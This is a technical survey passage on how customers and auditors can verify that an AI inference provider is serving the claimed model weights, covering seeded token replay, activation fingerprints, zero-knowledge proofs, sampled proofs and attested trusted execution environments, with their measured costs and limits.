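Token-DiFR, the main method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, does this for Gumbel-max sampling, which vLLM and most other modern serving programs use. For every token in the vocabulary, the server takes a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes a noise value *g* = −ln(−ln *u*). It multiplies the noise by the temperature *T*, adds the result to the token's logit *z*, and returns the token with the highest total:

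token = arg maxᵢ (*z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ)

Over many draws, this returns each token with exactly its softmax probability.

Suppose the auditor computes logits of 5.0 and 4.6 for two tokens, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives them noise of 0.2 and 0.7. The totals are 5.2 and 5.3, so the second token wins. If the provider returned the first token, its score is the winning total minus its own, 5.3 − 5.2 = 0.1. An honest provider could have returned it only if its logits differed from the auditor's by enough to close that gap. For example, if the provider's GPU computed 5.06 and 4.55, its totals were 5.26 and 5.25, and the first token was the correct choice. A third token with a total of 1.3 would score 4.0, which rounding can hardly explain.

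The seed makes the choice of token informative. The softmax gives the first candidate token a 60% chance when compared with the second alone, so a test on unseeded text would not flag either one.

The auditor sends a prompt with a seed, then feeds the prompt and the returned answer to a trusted copy of the model. One pass gives the logits at every position and is usually three to five times as fast as generating the text, because the GPU processes all positions at once. The auditor recreates the noise from the seed, scores every token and compares the average score with a threshold set from honest runs. The auditor caps the scores because some returned tokens would have been impossible under the agreed top-p setting and would otherwise have infinite scores.

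### What the seed makes visible

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open-weight models, using 2,000 prompts and up to 512 output tokens per prompt. The auditor used H200 GPUs. The table shows, for two of the models, how often the provider's token was the one the auditor's copy would have picked.

| What the provider ran | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed model, H200 GPU | 99% | 100% |
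| Claimed model, A100 GPU | 99% | 97% |
| Claimed model, H200 GPU, different serving software | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit weights, H200 GPU | 97% | 97% |
| 4-bit weights, H200 GPU | 92% | 93% |
| Claimed model, wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

The match rate stays above 98% in every honest set-up for Llama, but not for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. For Qwen, an honest provider with older GPUs matched the auditor no more often than a provider with 8-bit weights did. The last row shows that text is predictable enough for the model to pick at least three quarters of the tokens whatever the noise.

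The size of the gaps is more informative than the match rate. On Llama 3.1 8B, at least 99% of tokens from an honest provider scored zero, but the top 1% of tokens from the 4-bit copy scored above 1.04. The next table shows how the gaps add up over longer samples of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. With an 8-bit cache, the server keeps the right weights but compresses its stored results for earlier tokens. The restricted AUC covers only the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is below 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance.

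| Tokens | 4-bit weights, AUC | 4-bit weights, restricted AUC | 8-bit cache, AUC | 8-bit cache, restricted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Karvonen and colleagues achieve an AUC above 0.999 when detecting 4-bit weights from 300 tokens. An auditor who can't tolerate false alarms should plan for about 1,000 tokens, and several thousand for subtler changes, which is still only a handful of long answers.

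Mismatched GPUs weaken the test for the mixture-of-experts model. When the honest set included two GPU types, the test missed a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens. When the auditor and the provider used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to catch every fault the researchers tried. The researchers also left one honest set-up out of the main results for this model. It ran the right weights in a different serving program, but its scores were as bad as those of the 8-bit cache. Leaving it out makes the detection rates look better, and customers have to decide for themselves whether such a host counts as honest.

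Sharing the seed also prevents an evasion that works against tests on unseeded text. A provider with 4-bit weights can lower its temperature until its answers are, on average, no more surprising than the claimed model's. In the experiments, this reduced a detector based on average surprisal to near chance, while Token-DiFR still caught the provider. A provider could also draft each answer with a cheaper model and use the claimed model to replace every token that differs from the one it would choose with that seed, but this is speculative decoding, a legitimate way to serve the claimed model that gives the customer the right text.

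### What the provider has to allow

The provider has to disclose its sampling routine and let customers set a seed. Hosts that run vLLM already do both, and Karvonen and colleagues urge other hosts to adopt a common routine. They haven't tested the method on speculative decoding, where the provider would also need to record how it chose each token. Without a seed, an auditor can use average surprisal instead, but it needs five to ten times as many tokens to detect quantization.

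Seeded requests may also reveal the auditor. If few ordinary customers set a seed, an evasive provider can send those requests to the real model. An auditor would be harder to identify if the provider attached a seed to every answer after generating it.

At temperature 0 the noise drops out of the formula and the auditor needs no seed, so anyone can replay answers from an open-weight host. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues replayed about 500,000 tokens from each of five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the hosts' scores with those of local copies at known precisions. Groq's score fell between the 16-bit copy and the copy with an 8-bit cache. SiliconFlow, which advertises 8-bit weights, scored close to the 8-bit copy. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains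 much of their difference, so the result isn't evidence of worse weights. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that a dishonest provider could serve the real model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other setting.

### Fingerprints from inside the model

When the auditor's token matches the provider's, the auditor learns little about the numerical values that produced them. For a finer check, the provider can send a fingerprint, a short summary of the model's hidden state at some positions, and the auditor can compute the same summary while replaying the text.

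TOPLOC, a 2025 scheme by Ong and colleagues, records the positions and values of the 128 largest entries in the last hidden state and encodes them as a polynomial to save space. Activation-DiFR, the alternative that Karvonen and colleagues offer, multiplies the hidden state *a* by a matrix *P* with far fewer rows than columns. Both sides generate *P* from a shared seed, and the auditor measures the distance between the two results:

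*d* = ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖

where *â* is the auditor's own hidden state. Take a hidden state with four entries and a matrix with the rows (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5). If the auditor's hidden state is (2, 1, 0, −1), its fingerprint is (1.0, 1.0). An honest provider's state of (2.1, 1, 0, −1.1) gives (1.0, 1.1), at a distance of 0.1. A quantized model's state of (2.6, 0.7, 0.3, −1.2) gives (1.2, 1.7), at a distance of about 0.73. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances (the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma), so the provider can send a few numbers in place of the thousands in a real hidden state.

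On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and four were enough at a strict false-alarm rate. Detecting an 8-bit cache on Llama 3.1 8B with a restricted AUC of 0.999 required an average of 0.31 bytes per token with Activation-DiFR and 0.63 with TOPLOC. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the provider using A100 GPUs and the auditor using H200s, the figures were 7.25 and 32 bytes. Karvonen and colleagues say that TOPLOC's original rule, which uses one threshold for all models, fails to detect quantization. The weakness lies in the threshold, since TOPLOC's fingerprints detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens in their own tests once the threshold was fitted to the model.

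A more basic limit of fingerprints is that they show only that the claimed model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. As with log probabilities, a provider can have a cheaper model write the answer, run the claimed model over it once, and send the hidden states from that pass. The same limit appeared in the experiments, where Activation-DiFR, with a false-alarm rate below 1%, was no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or temperature, however many tokens it used.

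Karvonen and colleagues reply that a cheater must still run the claimed model, and so pays the costs it hoped to avoid. Judging by their own figures, this seems overstated. If one pass over finished text costs a quarter as much as generating it, and the substitute model costs a tenth as much as the claimed one, the cheater pays 35% of what an honest provider would, though keeping the claimed model in memory removes some of the saving. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using fingerprints together with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of tokens.

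### Recomputing every bit

Both kinds of replay tolerate small differences, so a provider can hide activity whose effects stay within the tolerance. This matters most when more than a customer's bill is at stake. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) considers rival nations that have agreed to limit AI development and inspect each other's data centres. An operator that complies only where it expects cheating to be caught could encode secret messages in the choice between nearly tied tokens, or run unreported computation on a server and blame the odd results on rounding.

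Cankaya's answer is that GPU results vary with the circumstances but repeat exactly when the circumstances are the same. He ran models on rented NVIDIA GPUs with unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software, and found no difference in a single bit when he fixed these conditions:

- the GPU model, though not the individual card;
- the versions of the serving program and the libraries beneath it;
- the format of the weights and the routine that handles it;
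- the number of GPUs that share each matrix multiplication;
- the batch size.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider has to log one extra integer per step. The content of the other requests in the batch never affected the results. The only true randomness came from a routine for some integer-quantized weights that uses the random-order additions described earlier, and switching to another routine for the same weights removed it. By comparison, Cankaya estimates that Thinking Machines Lab's batch-independent routines reduce throughput by about 20%.

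The auditor doesn't need the same GPUs either, according to the paper. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the arithmetic of four NVIDIA GPUs, the L40, L40S, A100 and H100, including the order of additions and the tables the chips use to approximate functions. The table for one exponential function is 4 GB. The program predicted the intermediate values of Qwen 3 4B bit for bit. Most of the tests covered single blocks of the model, and one covered a full pass through all 36 blocks.

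If this holds up, the check becomes pass or fail, with no threshold to dispute. A provider that misreports its GPU or software would usually fail, because its rounding errors would not match the reported setup. Adjacent batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, so a slightly misreported batch size could pass. But the evidence for emulation comes from one small model, and someone has to extend the emulator for each new chip and major software release. In Cankaya's tests, some library updates changed the hidden states by 1% to 5%. Processing the text in one fast pass also produces different rounding errors than generating it token by token, so an exact replay probably loses Token-DiFR's speed advantage. The provider must also disclose far more about its servers than commercial hosts usually do.

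### Commitment, proof and check

All these replays require the auditor to run the weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider can instead prove that secret weights produce a given output from a given prompt, without revealing anything else about the weights.

The provider first commits to the model's weights by publishing a cryptographic hash of them. The hash reveals nothing about the weights, but it would no longer match if the provider changed a single number. For each response, the provider then computes a proof that some set of weights with this hash produced the output. The auditor runs a short program that accepts or rejects the proof.

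Checking a computation can take less work than doing it. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a simple case in the 1970s. Suppose someone claims that the product of the matrices [1 2; 3 4] and [2 0; 1 3] is [4 6; 10 12]. The checker picks a random vector, say (1, 5), and multiplies it by the second matrix and then by the first, which gives (2, 16) and then (34, 70). Multiplying the vector by the claimed product also gives (34, 70), so the claim passes. If the 6 had been a 7, the result would have been (39, 70). The checker never multiplies two matrices, which saves nearly all the work when they are large. Proof systems for language models use related random checks and also hide the matrices.

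*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) applies the three steps layer by layer. The provider commits to the weights and to the hidden state after each layer, then proves for each layer that the committed weights turn the committed input into the committed output. The auditor checks each proof, and also checks that each layer's input commitment matches the previous layer's output commitment and that the last commitment matches the answer. A provider that swapped one layer would have to forge a proof or break the hash function, and Wang puts the chance of success at about 3 in 10³⁷ for a 32-layer model under standard assumptions. The proof ends at the model's output layer, so it doesn't cover the random draw of the token.

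The obstacle has always been the computation needed to make the proof. zkLLM, a 2024 system by Sun, Li and Zhang, needed 986 seconds to generate commitments and 803 seconds to prove one pass of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Proving each token's pass separately would take more than 18 days for a 2,000-token answer.

NanoZK's figures are for much smaller models. On one CPU, a full layer with a hidden state of 128 numbers took 94 seconds to prove, and the combined circuit for a 256-number layer ran out of memory. For GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and a hidden state of 768 numbers, Wang projects about 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or two minutes for the whole model on 12 GPUs. Llama 3 8B's hidden state has 4,096 numbers, 32 times as many as the largest layer he measured. Wang suggests using NanoZK for medical or legal decisions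 and after-the-fact audits, where minutes of proving are acceptable, and rules it out for live chat.

Proof systems use exact arithmetic, so most of them prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers. A server that runs ordinary floating-point arithmetic computes slightly different results. An honest provider may therefore return a token that the whole-number model would not have chosen, and have no valid proof for it.

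### Proving only a sample

*IMMACULATE* addresses both problems. It has the provider prove its computation for a small random sample of requests, and it measures how far the served model deviates from the full-precision model instead of requiring an exact match.

The provider commits to the full-precision weights in advance. With each answer, it also returns a commitment to the logits behind each token. The auditor sends requests that look like ordinary ones and reveals itself only after receiving the answer and the commitment, when it is too late for the provider to switch models. The provider must then run the full-precision model on the same tokens and prove how far the served probabilities were from that model's probabilities at each step. The distance is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the three-token example,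 lowering token A's logit from 2 to 1.9 gives a distance of 0.023.

On Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps for honest 16-bit serving, 1.7% for 8-bit weights and 11% when the 8-billion-parameter model was served instead. The auditor flags a response if too many of its steps exceed a limit. This rule caught between 1.3% and 10.3% of responses from 8-bit models, depending on the model and the dataset, and at least 42% of responses from a smaller substitute.

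An auditor who catches only 1% of bad responses can still expose a cheating provider by checking enough requests. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests, each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing it. The chance that *N* audits all miss is 0.999ᴺ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 audits, however many requests the provider serves in total. The proposed rule tolerates up to three flags a day, because an honest response might occasionally trip the limit. At 3,000 audits a day, the same provider would get at least four flags on about 35% of days, so the auditor would probably catch it within a week.

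The false-alarm rate is the least certain figure here. The researchers estimate it at below 1 in 100,000 per response, but they tested only thousands of responses, saw no false alarms, and extrapolated using a statistical model of rare events. They also argue, with a proof but no experiment, that the audit catches inflated token counts.

The prototype runs its proof step inside Intel TDX, a trusted execution environment on the CPU, so its results assume that the customer trusts Intel's hardware, although the paper's abstract promises detection "without trusted hardware" and the design allows for zero-knowledge proofs. Even in TDX, proving a response took 400 to 900 times as long as generating it on a GPU. Throughput for ordinary requests fell by 1% or less. An audit of 3,000 proofs would add little load for a provider with billions of requests a day. At 400 times the work, though, it would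 take as long as generating 1.2 million responses, so a small host would have to spread it over weeks or months.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) samples parts of the computation within each response instead. The provider commits once to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and serves requests in ordinary floating point. After each answer, a background process commits to the recorded computation, and a hash of the commitments determines which random pieces to prove. Each piece must match a reference calculation to within its known rounding error, so the method doesn't need a whole-number version of the model.

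Checking only a sample of pieces leaves room for some cheating. At the default setting, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in a stratum, or replace just under half of the tokens, on every response and still pass. The guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or the tokens are wrong, in which case each random piece misses the cheating with a probability of at most one half. Song allows a provider 2⁶⁴ attempts to find a sample that misses the cheating and wants the total chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, which requires 105 pieces in each of three categories (2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹). Lowering the tolerance to 10% takes 691 pieces per category and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song argues that real cheats are coarse. For instance, sending a request to a cheaper model makes every piece wrong.

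A provider could still skip the least important parts of the attention computation undetected, because this changes the results by less than rounding does. Song estimates that it could save up to 34% to 55% of the computation on long inputs if the provider knew exactly what to skip. The first version also doesn't cover log probabilities or customer-chosen sampling settings.

Generating proofs is still slow. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds on a GPU, although the auditor could check it in about 10 milliseconds. That run used a lighter setting than the 315-piece default, with 153 samples and an outside source of randomness. Song lists the zero-knowledge argument for this faster prover as unfinished. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. He has machine-checked much of the mathematics, and the system rejected no honest computation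 in his tests on five models, but others will need to test the whole system before a provider relies on it.

### Closed weights

Token-DiFR, activation fingerprints and bit-exact recomputation don't help the customer of a closed model, because whoever does the check has to run the weights. The developer can use them to check its own servers or a cloud company that hosts its model, and a regulator with access to the weights could do the same on the public's behalf. Among the methods that need no special hardware at the provider, only proofs can be checked by an outsider who never sees the weights. NanoZK, IMMACULATE and FlashProve-Next are all designed for this case, but only IMMACULATE has been tested on a 70-billion-parameter model, with its proof step run in Intel's enclave.

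A valid proof shows that the answer came from the committed weights, and for an open model anyone can compute the commitment from the published files. For a closed model, outsiders can't tell whether the committed weights are the ones the developer tested and advertised. A developer could commit to a cheaper model from the start and then honestly prove every answer. Customers would still know that they all get the same model and that any change requires a new commitment. To link the commitment to a model name and benchmark results, a trusted party would have to test the committed model, for example by running the benchmarks through the API and asking for a proof with each answer.

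## Verifying an endpoint that runs in attested hardware

A cryptographic proof requires so much computation because it has to cover every step the model computes. A provider can avoid that overhead by running the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), where the processor signs a statement about what it loaded. The auditor then checks a few signatures and hashes, and the model runs at close to its normal speed. This also works for closed weights.

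### What the hardware does

In an ordinary data centre, a control program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines and can read or change anything in their memory. Current server processors can block this access, using Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) on Intel chips and SEV-SNP on AMD chips. As Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to corrupt, replay or remap the contents. Intel's older SGX technology protects single programs and slows down badly when they outgrow a limited area of memory. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine with up to terabytes of memory, enough to hold a large model.

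When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes its initial contents to produce the measurement. Software inside the machine can later add hashes of the files it opens to a special register. Nobody can overwrite this register, only extend it by hashing the old value together with the new entry. Suppose the register used a much simpler rule, which multiplies the old value by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the entries 12, 45 and 30 would take the register to 12, 29 and 33. If someone changed the middle entry to 46, the register would end at 40 instead of 33. With a real hash, nobody can find a later entry that would bring the register back to the expected value.

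The processor puts these values in a report and signs it with a key that software cannot extract. The chip maker certifies the key. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes the report's fields, and the main ones correspond closely on the two processors.

| What the field covers | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| The virtual machine's memory at launch | MRTD | MEASUREMENT |
| A policy fixed at launch, such as a list of permitted programs | MR_CONFIG_ID | HOST_DATA |
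| Files opened while the machine runs | RTMR registers | Registers of a virtual security chip inside the machine |
| Data that the software inside chooses to include | REPORT_DATA | REPORT_DATA |

Large models run on GPUs, which CPU protections don't cover. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs, lists the H100, the B200 and the RTX Pro 6000 as GPUs that support it. In this mode the GPU starts in a protected state, encrypts traffic between itself and the CPU, and signs its own report. In a server with several GPUs, the hardware also encrypts the traffic between them over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. Cai and colleagues point out that the GPU still has to work with a protected virtual machine on the CPU, because the main serving program runs there.

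### The auditor's procedure

An auditor needs to make seven checks before using a signed report to support a claim about a particular answer. Skipping any one of them leaves the provider a way to cheat.

1. Send a fresh random number, called a nonce, with the request for a report. The software inside the TEE puts the nonce in the report's data field, and the processor signs it with everything else. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the reason, which is to prevent replay. Without a nonce, a provider could save a genuine report, replace the software, and send the old report to everyone who asks.

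2. Collect the GPU's report as well as the CPU's. The CPU report covers the virtual machine, but the GPU does nearly all of the model's arithmetic. An auditor who skips its report can't rule out that the protected machine is sending work to an ordinary GPU, where the operator could change the weights in memory or the results on their way back. The virtual machine should fetch the GPU's report itself, because otherwise the provider could show one from a GPU that has nothing to do with the endpoint.

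3. Check the signatures, the certificates and the revocation lists. The auditor checks the report against the certificate for the processor's key, then follows the chain of certificates up to the chip maker's own. Without the signature check, anybody could have written the report. Without the chain, the provider could have signed it with a key of its own. Revocation lists name the certificates that the chip maker no longer stands behind, so an auditor who ignores them may accept a report signed with a stolen key.

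4. Compare the measurement with a published build. The auditor builds the virtual machine's software from its source code and computes the measurement that the processor should have reported. The build has to be reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same file. Without this comparison, the auditor knows only that a real TEE is running some program, and the program could be forwarding every prompt to a cheaper model elsewhere. If the provider packages its software in containers, Imamura lists three things to compare: the measurement of the machine that starts the containers, the hash of the policy that says which containers may run, and the hash of the container named in that policy. An auditor who stops after the machine's measurement hasn't checked the serving software at all.

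5. Compare the weight hash with the claimed model. The program inside the TEE usually loads the weights after the machine has started, so it has to hash them itself. In the design described in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), it does this once at start-up and includes the result in the signed statement for every answer. For an open-weight model, the auditor hashes the developer's files and compares. Without this check, the right software could be running the wrong weights. Even a matching hash doesn't settle the precision, because a serving program can convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits as it loads them. The launch options and any system prompt should therefore be part of the attested data too.

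6. Confirm that the TEE created the key for the encrypted connection. A program in the TEE generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in protected memory and puts a hash of the public one in the report's data field, along with the nonce. The auditor checks that the connection uses this public key. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) traces the idea to earlier work that joined attestation to TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. Without this check, the provider could attest one honest machine and answer from another.

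7. Check the signature on the response. An encrypted connection convinces only the person at the other end of it. A customer who buys through a reseller, or who may have to show the evidence to somebody else, needs the TEE to sign each answer with a key that the report covers. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) have it sign a record that contains the prompt, the answer, the measurement, and hashes of the report and the deployment's settings. Without such a record, a reseller could attach a genuine report to an answer from a different model.

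Answers often arrive in pieces, and a signature has to cover the pieces in order. Guan hashes each piece together with the running hash of those before it, much like the register above, so a missing, reordered or truncated piece changes the final value. His scheme also lets the customer mark the signature as required. A server that can't sign must then return an error instead of an unsigned answer, which stops a provider from quietly dropping signatures.

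Customers' software can run all these checks every time it opens a connection, which removes two of the main difficulties with sampling. An endpoint usually consists of many servers and a report covers only one of them, so an occasional audit would miss a substitute model on another server. But if customers refuse every connection that lacks a valid report, the provider can't divert their requests to such a server. The provider also gains nothing by recognising the auditor, since ordinary customers make the same checks. It could still program the attested software to divert requests, but anyone who read the published source code could find this.

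Some providers will want to keep their serving software secret, which prevents the auditor from computing the expected measurement. The provider supplies it instead, and the auditor learns only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running inside the TEE". He proposes using two more TEEs. One builds the secret source code and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the measurement of the finished program. The other runs automated checks on the same source and signs the results along with the source's hash. If both statements contain the same source hash, and the endpoint's report contains the finished program's measurement, the auditor knows that the running program was built from code that passed those checks. The build and checking tools have to be public, because otherwise the auditor would have the same problem with them.

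Imamura's prototype runs a security checker for Python code inside SGX, so nobody has yet shown the method on a full model server. A model provider could more easily use open-source serving software and keep only the weights secret.

### Checking one endpoint

Cai and colleagues built a research prototype of such an endpoint for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, though a commercial service would need more. The information page lists the endpoint's address, the model's name, a 384-bit measurement and a hash of the public key for encrypted connections. It also links to the signed report, the certificate for the AMD processor's key, and the files from which the virtual machine starts: its firmware, a Linux kernel, a small start-up disk and the kernel's command line.

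The auditor checks the report's signature against the certificate and the certificate against AMD's. The auditor then recomputes the measurement from the start-up files and the number of virtual processors (32). If the result matches the value in the report, the machine started from exactly those files.

The measurement covers the main disk, which holds the inference program, indirectly through the command line. The command line contains the expected hash of the disk partition, and a program on the start-up disk checks the partition against it. If the provider alters the inference program, the partition no longer matches the hash. If the provider also updates the hash in the command line, the measurement changes and the auditor's comparison fails.

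The inference program also checks the weights by their hash, and it accepts only one hash for each model name. The auditor can read the program's source code to find the hash it accepts for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then compare it with the hash of Meta's published files. Changing a single weight would cause a mismatch, even though the processor never measured the weights itself.

Finally, the auditor connects to the endpoint and compares the server's public key with the hash on the information page. The page also lets the auditor check the public certificate log, where a second certificate for the same address would appear.

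These published details leave out three of the seven checks. They include no nonce, and the report is a fixed file, so an auditor can't tell when the processor signed it. This matters less if the signed report contains the hash of the connection key. Only a machine that holds the private key can complete the connection, so a provider that has since moved to a different machine can't reuse the old report. The details also include no GPU report, so the auditor has to find where the source code makes the virtual machine check the GPU. They don't cover signatures on individual answers either, so a customer who buys through a reseller has no proof of which machine wrote them. The linked files are already built, so an auditor can hash the downloaded kernel to learn which kernel started, but has to build it from source, or trust someone who did, to know what it does.

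### Connecting a closed model to its evaluation

For a closed model, the auditor has no published weights to hash, so Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one particular hash. As with committed weights in a cryptographic proof, the customer then knows that the weights haven't changed, even by amounts far too small for a statistical test to detect, but not that the original weights were good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* describes an extreme case, in which a provider commits to a large model padded with zeros and filler, then runs only a much smaller model inside it.

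The customer needs someone independent to test those exact weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this when neither side trusts the other. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the evaluator doesn't want to hand over the test questions, because the developer could train the model on them. Both can give their files to a TEE instead.

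The evaluation starts with a new TEE, which creates a key pair and publishes an attestation containing the public key. The developer and the evaluator check the attestation, then encrypt their files so that only this TEE can open them. The TEE runs the evaluator's code on the model in a sandbox, an isolated area that stops either side's code from interfering with the TEE's own records. The TEE then releases a single overall score and a signed statement containing that score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The statement goes into a public log.

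When customers later use the model, another TEE fetches the statement from the log, loads the developer's weights, and stops if their hash differs from the one in the statement. Each answer comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the score. The customer can then confirm that the model answering them has exactly the same weights as the one the evaluator tested, which sampling can't establish for a closed model. Neither the customer nor the evaluator sees the weights.

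The researchers tried the design with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines, which run only on CPUs. They used 500 prompts from each of three tests. The table includes accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
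| No enclave, 4 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores, 4-bit weights | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, L40S GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only 10%, but it doubled the cost because it needed a larger rented machine. Most of the expense came from using CPUs instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure matches the CPU without the enclave. According to their table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, and a test that generates 100,000 tokens would take 15 hours. They expected a version on protected GPUs to reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements suggest that the overhead could be much lower and that protection now works across several GPUs, which would remove a limitation they had listed.

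The prototype could fit only a 4-bit copy of the model. The design includes an optional step in which a TEE makes the smaller copy and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. The researchers say the developer could then deploy the full model and present the copy's score as a valid approximation. But in their results, the copy scored 51.4% and the 16-bit model 58.9%. A difference in context size may explain part of the gap, but it would be safer to evaluate the same files that customers will use.

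A developer can also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so a signed result doesn't mean that no other audit failed. Imamura notes this limitation of his own scheme and recommends that customers or regulators specify the tests they require in advance.

Attested software can also check the bill, which testing the output text can't do. In Du and colleagues' design, a program in the TEE counts the tokens the model processes, including hidden reasoning, and ties the count to the request. They also tested a lighter version in which the provider signs ordinary receipts. Across five models, its throughput was 94% to 107% of the normal rate, and it added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request.

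### What protection costs

Cai and colleagues measured how much a TEE slows Llama-3-8B on one H100. With one request at a time, throughput fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 requests at once, it fell from 971 to 943, or 3%. The wait for the first token grew by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. Providers serve many customers at once and charge by the token, so the 3% loss is closer to what a TEE would cost them.

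Asad and Grunseid explain why the percentage of throughput lost depends on the load. The GPU's arithmetic runs at full speed in protected mode, but each command from the CPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because the hardware encrypts the channel. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B on a B200, vLLM sent about 185 commands for every step of generation. This added about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds, and throughput fell by a third. A step that serves more customers takes longer, but the added time stays the same, so the loss would be only about 9% for a step that normally takes 22 milliseconds.

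Software can avoid much of this slowdown by sending the GPU one large bundle of commands instead of many small ones. It can also keep the GPU working while each new token travels back to the CPU. The standard release of SGLang, another serving program, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput with Qwen3-8B because it made the GPU wait for each token's transfer. A patched version running Qwen2.5-72B on one GPU lost less than 1% in most tests.

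Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented Google Cloud server and found larger losses than the Berkeley team did. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, as percentages of the protected speed. As percentages of the unprotected speed, which the other studies use, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%. They didn't investigate what the software was doing, so these figures may include delays that a provider could remove. They suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

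Splitting a model across several GPUs adds more overhead, because the GPUs exchange intermediate results and the hardware encrypts them. Asad and Grunseid measured this on up to eight B200s, with models including MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5-397B.

| Source | GPUs | Model and load | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama-3-8B, 1 request at a time | 15% |
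| Cai and colleagues | 1 H100 | Llama-3-8B, 64 requests at once | 3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 2,048 tokens | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of runs |
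| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 4,000 tokens | 11% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Qwen3.5-397B, prompts of 32,000 tokens | 2% |

The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, so the loss is greatest when answers are short. As prompts get longer, the loss grows if the provider splits every multiplication in the attention layers across the GPUs, but shrinks if each GPU handles the attention for its own requests, as in the Qwen3.5-397B tests.

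The smallest losses all come from two employees of Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company with an interest in low figures. They also publish their unfavourable results, and their explanation accounts for most of the variation between studies. They didn't measure attestation or the protected machine's startup time. Copying data from the CPU to the GPU was about 15 times slower in protected mode, which would delay a provider that often loads new models but hardly affect one that keeps the same weights in memory. Based on these numbers, a provider with well-tuned software could attest a large model and lose a few percent of its throughput. Cryptographic proofs still take minutes for a single pass through a much smaller model.

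### Checking an ordinary GPU from a protected CPU

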